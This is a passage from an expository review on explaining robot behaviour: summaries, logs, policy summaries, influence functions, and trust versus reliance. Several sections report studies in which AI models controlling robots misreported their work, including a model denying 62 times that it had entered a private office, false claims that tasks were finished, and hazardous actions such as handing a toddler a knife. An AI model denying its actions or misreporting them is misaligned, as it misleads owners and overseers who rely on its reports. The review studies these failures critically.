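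In 18 recorded runs, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. When the robot was unsure about a case, it left the case for the person. For each run, the knowledge base stores the duration, the number of inspections and the "cost", which is how many times the robot was unsure. Logical rules then compare the runs, for example labelling a run with a lower cost "cheaper".

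The rules also sort runs into typical and atypical. For each property, a program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs. If five runs took 28, 29, 31, 33 and 40 minutes, the range must cover at least four of them, so it is 28 to 33 minutes and excludes the 40-minute run. A run is typical only if all three of its properties are within their ranges.

An older program turns these facts into text that is accurate but almost unreadable, with sentences such as "'Plan X cost' has value '0'". A language model then rewrites it. In the paper's example, the rewritten text describes plan X as lower in cost, faster, shorter and better than plan Y, and gives the figures for both. Across all 153 pairs of runs, the rewritten text was 33% to 93% shorter, depending on the level of detail. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from about 1,789 words to 132.

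Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked whether the meaning had survived by measuring how similar the two texts were, and got averages between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. But the measure only counts how often each word occurs, so "Plan X is shorter than plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than plan X" would score 1. The test therefore can't show that the language model's output is free of false facts, even though the knowledge base guards against them in its input. Checking each rewritten comparison against the stored facts would be a better test, and a program could probably do much of it.

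Even a perfect rewording would answer only part of the owner's question, because the knowledge base records that the robot was unsure three times in run Y, but not what made it unsure.

### True events and an invented reason

All these systems have a weakness that better summaries don't remove. The program that writes the account is often not the one that chose the action. Suppose the kitchen arm's log boils down to this:

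| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Instruction: put the mug on the shelf |
| 0:02 | Detector: mug on the left, bowl on the right |
| 0:06 | Gripper closes on the bowl |
| 0:12 | Bowl on the shelf |

From this log, a language model might write, "I saw the mug and the bowl, and I took the bowl because it was easier to reach." The events are correct, but nothing in the log supports the reason. "I saw the mug" is also doubtful, because if the entry at 0:02 came from a separate object detector, the arm's own network may still have missed the mug. The log would also look the same whichever of the four possible causes led the arm to take the bowl.

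HEXAR mostly avoids this problem because people designed the robot's components and gave them readable messages. For example, an engineer wrote the rule that charging disables driving, and the log records that it applied. A VLA that turns images directly into movements has no such message to record. Love and colleagues accept that explanations can be only as good as the information the robot makes available. They recommend continuously logging key events from sensing, decisions and movement, since nobody can predict which ones will help answer a later question. For a VLA, a useful log would have to include the exact images, the instruction and any random noise used to produce each plan, so that an engineer could rerun the decision with one thing changed.

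Invented reasons can be hard to notice because they sound like what people expect. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 people in the UK saw a picture of a household robot and wrote the explanations they would expect for ten of its actions. Most of the 1,800 answers attributed perceptions, desires or thoughts to the robot, such as wanting to look after someone's health. This was true even for a robot that looked nothing like a person, though more human-like robots drew more such answers. Kopecka and Such didn't test whether people believe such explanations. "I wanted to keep the mug safe" would fit these expectations, but an imitation-trained arm may contain nothing that corresponds to such a desire.

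### When the same model acts and reports

Some robots now take their movements from a general-purpose language model that can also answer questions, so the system that acted also explains the action. The benefit is limited because the model generates its explanation in a new step and may not have kept the evidence it needs.

In *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026), six such models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a simulated arm on ten long LIBERO tasks. At each step, the model named a target position for the hand and wrote a short note on what it observed and why it chose the motion. When it declared the task finished or gave up, it had to write what it wished it had known at the start. The models could reread all their earlier notes but received only the two latest sets of camera images, so a model looking back on a grasp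 it had missed 30 steps earlier had to rely on its notes and the position readings.

In 287 of 1,800 runs, the model declared the task finished. Every such declaration was false, because the simulator ended a run as soon as the task was complete. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had put the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket but left the alphabet soup it was supposed to fetch on the table. Espinola and colleagues treat these declarations as mistaken beliefs. That is the natural reading, but they don't report checking each run for signs that the model had recognized the task was unfinished.

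They also warn that the models' notes on their failures may not give the real causes. Many notes said that the arm stopped short of its target, and measurements confirmed this: on average, it covered only about 64% to 72% of the requested distance. But the share of failure notes that mentioned the problem ranged from 16% for Gemini-4 Argon to 91% for Claude Opus 5. Someone who read only Gemini's notes could easily have missed a fault that affected every model.

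### Denying what the model knew or suspected

A false report can also contradict what the model identified. Suppose the kitchen arm reports "The mug is on the shelf" when the object is a bowl. If its model mistook the bowl for a mug, the report is false but matches the model's identification, and the remedy is better perception. If the model identified the bowl correctly, the report contradicts that identification, and better cameras won't help.

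*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 runs that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Misperception can't excuse those 62 denials, but they may not all be equally dishonest. A model that knew it had been in the office said something it believed to be false. A model that only suspected it had been there overstated its confidence by denying it, when it could have said it wasn't sure.

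The models in the study also often misunderstood their surroundings, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues connect this to their unsafe behaviour, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 bringing a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. When the researchers described the same situations in text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. A model's honesty in a written test is therefore weak evidence about its honesty when it controls a robot. The 62% figure is not an estimate of how often a household robot would deny what it had done, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures.

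*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar gap between how models judge danger and how they act. Its benchmark has 91 hazardous household scenes, such as an instruction to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. Ten of twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of runs when they controlled the robot. In about half of the runs that caused harm, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

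This makes questioning a model afterwards unreliable in another way. When asked about the microwave, the model may well recognise that closing the door was dangerous, and its answer could suggest that it had considered the danger at the time. A log of what it wrote while acting might not mention the cat, but that doesn't prove the model failed to detect it, since a model need not write down everything it detects.

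To check a robot's denial, the owner needs a record that the model didn't write. A log of the robot's position would show whether it had entered the office, but not whether the model had information that the office was private.

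## Showing a person what the robot has learned overall

Someone teaching the kitchen arm, or deciding whether to let it handle good glasses unsupervised, needs to know how it will behave next week as well as why it took the bowl today. Nobody can watch the arm in every possible situation, so researchers look for quicker ways to give people an accurate mental model, a set of beliefs about how the robot works and what it will do next.

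### Keeping the teacher informed

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways a robot can inform the person teaching it.

| Channel | Example | What the teacher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The arm exaggerates its reach towards one object and away from the others | Where it is going |
| Speech | The robot answers "When do you inspect a part?" | A rule that roughly describes its behaviour |
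| Displays | A screen or headset shows the next positions of the hand | The planned path |
| Touch | A wristband vibrates | That the robot is unsure |
| Questions | The robot shows two ways to carry a chair leg and asks which is better | What it has not yet worked out |

Exaggerated motion helps because a direct path is often ambiguous. If the mug and the bowl are side by side, the hand moves in nearly the same direction for either one until the last moment. If the arm mistakenly swings wide towards the bowl, its owner has time to stop it but doesn't learn why it made the mistake. The method also requires the arm's goal to be known in advance, and many VLAs output movements without specifying a goal.

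A robot's questions can reveal what it has already learned. If it offers two movements that both reach the chair leg but then go to different places, the teacher can infer that it knows how to fetch the leg but not where to put it. Habibian and colleagues point out that when engineers try to make robots learn from fewer questions and corrections, they also give the teacher fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

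The survey includes an experiment in which 12 people taught a partly trained robot arm to assemble a chair. They could stop the arm and guide it by hand to the right position. Each person used three versions of the system. The first communicated only through the arm's movements. The second also showed the arm's next target positions on a screen, in green when confidence was high and red when it was low. The third showed the positions in an augmented-reality headset, which draws images over the real scene, and squeezed the person's wrist when confidence was low. To measure confidence, the software compared the targets produced by several networks trained on the same demonstrations, and treated a target as uncertain if the networks' results differed too much.

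When people had only the arm's movement to go on, they misread which chair leg it was working on in 35% of trials and so taught it about the wrong one. This never happened with the screen or the headset, and the arm also made smaller errors after people taught it using either of them. Errors were smallest with the headset and wristband, although several people preferred the screen because the headset was heavy.

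Both displays marked the place the arm was about to reach, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The experiment is good evidence that showing the next target improves teaching, but it did not test whether people could predict what the arm would do with a different chair. A green marker can also mislead, since networks that learned from the same few demonstrations may all output the same wrong position.

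### Picking the situations that matter

To judge a policy as a whole, a person could watch recordings of it, but most of what a robot does is uneventful. A policy summary is a short set of clips that a program selects because they are informative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select them by how much the choice of action matters:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q* is again the action value, or expected total reward. When the arm's hand is empty and far from everything, moving left might be worth 5.0 and moving right 4.9, which gives an importance of 0.1. When the hand is holding a glass above the floor, keeping its grip might be worth 5.0 and letting go −20, which gives an importance of 5.0 − (−20) = 25. The summary would skip the first situation and show the second.

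Amir and Amir tested software that summarizes a program's behavior in short clips, using programs that play a version of Ms. Pac-Man. The software ran each program through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replaces that clip if the new moment is more important. This keeps the summary from filling up with near-identical escapes from ghosts.

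In the first of two studies, 40 people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with these summaries as with random clips, so someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with the summaries. The advantage was clear only when the programs differed moderately in skill. Clips from the start of the game were much worse, probably because the best player took more risks early on. In the second study, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with the more varied summaries as with random clips.

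People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second study, they chose better with the basic summaries than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary leaves out.

Amir and Amir's formula can overstate a moment's importance when the robot has many possible actions, because it counts the worst one even if the robot would never take it. The arm could always drop a glass it was holding, so every moment of holding one would look important. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the average action value instead of the lowest. If nine actions are worth 5.0 and one is worth −20, Amir and Amir's formula gives 5.0 − (−20) = 25. The average is 2.5, so Huang and colleagues' version gives 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5.

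Both versions rely on the robot's own estimates. An arm that has not learned that glasses break might value letting go at 4.9, so its summary would leave out the situation its owner most needs to see. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) adds that such methods ignore what the viewer already believes. A clip of the arm avoiding the kettle gives no new information to someone who has seen it do so every morning.

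Policies that learn only by imitation have no action values. Huang and colleagues also describe a version that needs only the policy's probabilities, and treats a situation as important if the policy strongly prefers a few actions. They trained their policies to act as randomly as possible wherever the choice made little difference, so a strong preference indicated that the choice mattered. Imitation learning doesn't encourage this randomness, so a policy may strongly prefer one action even when others would work as well. For example, an arm may always lift the mug with the same turn of the wrist because every demonstrator did.

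### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues call these important situations critical states and tested whether seeing them helps people decide when to take control. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute rollout of each, or the policies' actions in random situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine pictured situations.

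People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings followed the same trend, but the differences were not significant. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy, so they relied more on the worse policy too.

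Another study used the game Pong to examine which faults people notice, with 72 participants. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one fault. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the wrong action. When a set lacked an important situation, trust did not measurably fall, and people were only slightly more inclined to take over. Such an omission is hard to spot because the viewer has to think of a situation that isn't on the screen. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set would have taken over needlessly, in a situation much like one they had just watched the policy handle correctly.

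### Checking whether a correction helped

Correcting a robot can make it worse elsewhere, though its teacher may assume that it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people who corrected a program as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the software proposed the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections. Most participants could then accept or reject it.

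Some people compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, while others compared them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference judged it correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking people whether they liked the explanation would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

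Seeing the same board did help people judge it. They recognised improvements there 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrasting board. Someone who has just taught the kitchen arm to grasp a mug could therefore benefit from seeing both that mug and a shelf where the old and new behaviour differ. But finding the shelf that shows the difference most clearly requires running and scoring both policies in many situations, which is much easier in a simulator than in a home.

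### Copying a policy into a readable form

A summary shows examples and leaves the viewer to work out the rule. Engineers can instead state the rule by training a readable copy of the policy. They run the original network, record the actions it chooses in many situations, and fit a decision tree to these records. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the mug closer than 40 cm?", whose answers lead to an action. The copy can also be a short program. Of the 34 works on readable copies in Saulières's survey, half use decision trees. Another 54 works in the survey learn a more understandable policy directly, with no original to copy.

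To measure how well a copy matches, engineers count how often it chooses the same action as the original:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{situations in which both choose the same action}}{\text{all situations tested}}$$

Suppose the kitchen arm has learned to take whatever stands on the coaster. In 1,000 recorded decisions, the mug is on the coaster 980 times and the bowl 20 times. A copy of the network with the single rule "take the mug" agrees with the network 98% of the time, and its rule sounds like what the owner wants. If the owner then puts the bowl on the coaster, the copy predicts that the arm will take the mug, but the arm takes the bowl. Agreement was high because only 20 of the recorded decisions distinguished the two rules. In a kitchen where the bowl is always on the coaster, agreement would be zero.

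A copy that agrees with the network on most decisions can still differ from it at least once in most rollouts. If they agree on 98% of decisions, and disagreements occur independently, the chance that they agree on 100 decisions in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. One early disagreement may be harmless, or it may lead the copy into situations that the network never reached. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the copy control a simulated arm, recording what the network would have done in each situation, and adding those decisions to the training records. This tests more situations, but only those that arise in the simulator.

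A larger tree can match the network more closely, but nobody can read a tree with thousands of questions. Trees also need inputs that mean something to people. So for a VLA, someone would first have to supply named quantities, such as the positions of objects, as they would for a causal model.

As long as the network controls the robot, the tree copied from it is an after-the-fact explanation. If an engineer let the tree control the arm instead, the tree's questions would determine the actions, but the arm would probably lose some of the skill that made the network worth using.

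### Tracing behaviour back to demonstrations

A robot's behaviour also has a history. To find out whether one demonstration taught the arm to take the bowl, an engineer could delete it, retrain the network and see what changes. With hundreds of demonstrations, this would take hundreds of training runs. As *TUCO* (2026) explains, influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating what would happen if one example counted very slightly more:

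$$\Psi = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell$$

Here *f* is the quantity of interest, such as a movement, and ∇*f* is its gradient with respect to the network's adjustable numbers. The loss ℓ measures how badly the network matches the demonstration, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. *H* describes how sharply the average loss over all demonstrations curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to those numbers. With *n* demonstrations, deleting one changes *f* by an estimated −Ψ/*n*.

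For example, a policy might have one adjustable number, the height at which the hand closes, and learn from demonstrations at 10, 10 and 16 cm. If the loss is half the squared difference, training sets the height to their average, 12 cm. For the demonstration at 16 cm, ∇ℓ is 12 − 16 = −4. Both ∇*f* and *H* are 1, so Ψ is 4, and the estimated effect of deleting that demonstration is −Ψ/3, or −1.33 cm. Retraining without it would lower the height by 2 cm. The estimate is more accurate when each demonstration affects the average less. With 99 demonstrations at 10 cm and one at 16 cm, the estimated effect of deleting the one at 16 cm is −0.0594 cm, and the true change is −0.06 cm.

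In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) extend this from single movements to success and failure. They run the policy, score each rollout 1 for success and −1 for failure, and estimate how much more likely each demonstration made the actions in that rollout. A demonstration gets a negative score if it mostly made actions in failed rollouts more likely. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a simpler target: how well the policy matches demonstrations kept out of training. Agia and colleagues argue that a good match does not always mean the robot succeeds.

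In one test, a real arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. The researchers had deliberately paired each movement with a background colour in most demonstrations. In front of the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the arm often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts, and in 84% after the researchers removed the demonstrations with the worst scores and retrained it.

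This is stronger evidence than a list of influential demonstrations, because the researchers changed the training data and the behaviour improved. But the scores don't show what is wrong with the demonstrations they identify. The researchers knew about the white background because they had planted it. An engineer who didn't know would have to look through the worst demonstrations and guess what they had in common.

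The estimates are also noisy when there are few rollouts, they ignore how demonstrations work in combination, and computing them for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. Agia and colleagues calculated theirs for small policies that each do one task, though the demonstrations they selected also improved the VLA π0. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the estimates to π0 itself. It covers only the demonstrations used to fine-tune the model for its tasks, so it could miss the source of behavior that π0 learned in earlier training.

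To investigate why the arm took the bowl, an engineer could look up the demonstrations that did the most to make that grasp likely. If they all show someone putting a bowl on the shelf in the same kitchen, the arm may have replayed a memorised movement. If they show people lifting wide, shallow mugs, it may have mistaken the bowl for a mug. The engineer could test either guess by deleting those demonstrations and retraining the arm.

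### Failures outside the sample

All these methods start from a limited set of situations. Amir and Amir's clips came from 50 games, and Huang and colleagues chose their driving situations from 10,000 steps. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 runs, and if it doesn't appear, no method of selecting clips can show it.

More runs under the same conditions may not help. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, an arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations the arm slid the bin, and in the rest it first picked the bin up and repositioned it. The trained policy always slid it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, a change invisible from outside, and the policy failed every time. Clips recorded with the original bin would have shown the arm sliding it, with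 no sign of this failure. Once the failures had been recorded, influence estimates helped the researchers select better demonstrations, and success rose to between 84% and 88%.

Letting people choose which clips of a robot's behaviour to watch can help them find faults. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built *ASQ-IT*, a search tool for clips of a simulated car. A user can ask, for example, for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The researchers hid a fault in the car's policy that made it start trying to hit other cars when it reached a particular position on the road. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight with the search tool and five with a fixed set of 40 highlights. Those with the search tool did better, and they used it to test and reject their own theories. The groups were small, and the students knew there was a fault.

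The tool searches a library of prerecorded clips. If the car never reached the trigger during recording, a search for it would return nothing, and the user might wrongly conclude that the car drives safely there.

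## Whether explanations lead operators to rely on the robot when they should

An operator who has watched clips of the kitchen arm still has to decide, each time it reaches out, whether to let it continue. An explanation helps if it improves those decisions. Many researchers instead measure whether people say they trust the robot more after hearing the explanation, which is easier.

### Trust and reliance

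*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to rely on a robot when the outcome is uncertain and something is at risk. Reliance is the act itself, such as leaving a robot arm alone while it lifts a glass. An operator overrelies by letting the arm continue when it is about to fail, and underrelies by stopping it when it would have succeeded. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, so a questionnaire can't detect it directly.

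In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged guide robot that talks while it leads a person along a corridor. An object detector lists the obstacles, a route planner supplies the next turns, and a language model condenses both into a short message such as "Chair on left, moving right". Two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people in eye masks each walked with the robot six times and filled in a questionnaire after every walk. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more (the correlation was 0.949, where 1 is the maximum), but their questionnaire answers don't show whether they relied on the robot when they should have.

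The researchers measured only ratings, and these would probably correlate highly whatever the explanations were like, because the same 12 people answered both sets of questions straight after the same walk and some of the trust questions were about how well the robot communicated. The robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and its detector missed walls and support beams that some participants bumped into. The researchers didn't test whether people stopped following it at those moments. Both of the blind or visually impaired participants said they found the robot trustworthy because it sounded definite, but it would have sounded just as definite when it was wrong about a turn.

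People may follow a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people through a building, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment measured actual reliance, and an explanation that raised these people's trust would not have helped them.

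Trust ratings can also be a poor guide to which parts of a robot make it perform well. *A Tale of Two Explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust ratings more than a written summary did. But the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles.

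### A hundred runs

Suppose the kitchen arm would succeed in 80 of its next 100 runs, and before each run an operator either accepts it or steps in. A persuasive explanation makes every run sound sensible, whereas a diagnostic one looks different when the arm is about to fail.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Diagnostic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted, of 80 | 64 | 76 | 68 |
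| Bad runs accepted, of 20 | 16 | 19 | 5 |
| All runs accepted | 80 | 95 | 73 |
| Right decisions | 68 | 77 | 83 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 95% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 1.71 |

A right decision is either accepting a good run or stopping a bad one, so without an explanation the operator makes 64 + 4 = 68. The hit rate is the share of good runs that the operator accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of bad runs that the operator accepts, and the name is confusing because no alarm sounds. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells good runs from bad:

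$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 25% becomes −0.67, so the diagnostic explanation has a sensitivity of 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71. When the two rates are equal, sensitivity is zero, and the operator's decisions are no better than chance.

The persuasive explanation adds nine right decisions only because most runs are good, so accepting more of them is usually right. It doesn't help the operator tell good runs from bad ones. An operator who accepted every run without looking at the arm would make 80 right decisions, three more than one given the persuasive explanation.

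Counting right decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a failed run breaks a glass and is ten times as bad as a needless interruption, the total harm is 16 × 10 + 16 = 176 without an explanation, 194 with the persuasive one and 62 with the diagnostic one. The persuasive explanation prevents 12 needless interruptions but adds three failures, so it does more harm than good once a failure is more than four times as bad as an interruption.

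Some common checks for overreliance would miss an operator who has no idea which runs will fail. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) suggests that reliance may be excessive when people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right, or accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The operator with no explanation passes both checks, because they accept 80% of runs from an arm that succeeds 80% of the time, and accept good and bad runs at the same rate.

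### Predicting what the robot will do

Asking people to predict a robot's next move is a stricter test than asking whether they trust it, because a prediction can be wrong. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, in situations such as meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants chose from six options for what the robot would do next.

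| Signal from the robot | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

The high scores for speech and text are unsurprising, since the words were phrases such as "TURNING LEFT". Without any signal, people were right about one time in seven but rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled their accuracy but lowered their confidence to 4.2. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals, so a researcher with only trust ratings might have concluded that the signals hardly mattered.

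An explanation can also raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with answers from GPT-4, an older language model. Participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of each question, for example with "all birds" replaced by "some birds". They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each round.

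Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what the model will do. But the gain is small enough that it could come from thinking about the question a second time, since everyone saw the explanation in the second round. The result also depended on how the researchers changed the question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the new version.

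The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but could mislead when they contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on it. One participant read that delivering mail was less dangerous than some other jobs, decided that GPT-4 would therefore call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. An owner could make the same kind of mistake with the kitchen arm. The explanation "I hold mugs by the handle" may leave the owner feeling well informed, but it doesn't cover a mug without a handle.

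Other language models that took the test in place of people gained far more, 15 to 32 percentage points on average. Their predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people in such a study.

The CW-Net experiments with recorded drives also tested prediction, not reliance. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) describes a measure between the two. Participants bet on whether a robot would succeed at its next attempt, and they lost $2 of their payment whenever they bet on success and the robot failed. Betting gives people a reason to report their doubts honestly, but it doesn't let them stop the robot.

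### Accepting and overriding

To measure reliance, researchers have to let people accept or reject what a machine proposes. The strongest recent experiments do this with AI advice about recorded cases. Participants had no moving robot arm to watch and usually had time to think, so the results apply only partly to robot operators.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 security alerts from drones. A classifier had given a verdict on each alert, and the researchers picked the alerts so that 14 verdicts were right and six wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also had a dashboard showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. A third group could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Each person gave a judgment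 before and after using these aids.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the verdict | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong at first, then switched to a correct verdict | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right at first, and held firm against a wrong verdict | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. However, the chatbot group was barely more accurate than the 70% a person would have scored by agreeing with every verdict from the classifier. When people in this group were right and the classifier disagreed, they usually gave up their own judgment. Trust ratings did not reveal this problem, since they were nearly equal at 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent summaries made people less inclined to look at the measurements themselves.

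*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from explanations written by a language model, in an experiment with 320 people. Participants judged whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but they were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

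The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overdone, but it did slow them down. Timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the real delay was longer than the measured one. That delay would be too long for an operator with two seconds to stop a robot arm.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real experiment much like the 100 runs. Participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data and was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of data, a written explanation, or both. The share of right decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the fullest. People who saw more accepted more of the advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad, so the rise does not show better judgment about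 when to rely on the AI. Across all versions, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore accepted about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice, a sensitivity of only 0.3. Participants were less accurate than the AI alone in every version.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found the same trade-off among teachers and novices who judged tutors' replies. Written reasoning from the AI made them less likely to reject its correct suggestions but also more likely to accept its wrong ones.

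*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance more common than overreliance when people work with AI. If an operator keeps interrupting an arm that almost never fails, and its rare failures do little harm, a persuasive explanation can help by making the operator more willing to accept the arm's actions. That doesn't justify persuasion when a robot handles glasses near a child. Even for the reliable arm, the benefit of greater acceptance is no reason to prefer an explanation to a notice saying "This arm usually succeeds."

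### Explanations that fit mistakes equally well

A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any action. If the kitchen arm reaches for the bowl, its display can show that the bowl is stable and within easy reach. If the arm reaches for the mug instead, the display can show the same two reasons. Such an explanation can't help an operator tell the arm's correct actions from its mistakes, because it doesn't depend on whether the arm is making a mistake.

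*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. According to the paper, explanations can improve judgment when they show where the person's reasoning differs from the model's.

Transparency about how a robot works may not be enough either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot whether it communicated with high or low transparency. They most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something.

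A robot can also explain a good action badly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car always drove correctly. Each person saw every drive three times, once with a correct explanation, once with an explanation that gave the wrong reason, and once with an explanation that misstated both the action and the reason. In an example of the last kind, the car braked for a pedestrian while announcing that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

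| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on it, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on it than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

These are ratings and stated preferences, since nobody could take the wheel. The researchers were surprised that identical driving earned lower ratings. The reaction may be sensible, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian might have misperceived the road. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the explanation was produced. An error in a built-in explanation is a reason to worry about the driving, but an error in an after-the-fact explanation may lie entirely in the explanation, and the passenger would then be taking over from a car that was driving well.

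The passengers could catch these errors because they could see the road. This suggests that an explanation meant for operators should contain something they can check before the robot acts. If the explanation is "I am about to pick up this", with an outline around the bowl, the owner, who asked for the mug, can see at once that something is wrong. "I chose the most suitable container" gives the owner nothing to check beforehand, even if it is faithful. The outline doesn't show which of the four causes made the arm choose the bowl, so an engineer would still need the other methods.

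### Showing the goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested displays of this kind on a real arm. The arm shares control with a person who steers it with a joystick. It guesses which object the person wants and blends the two movements:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

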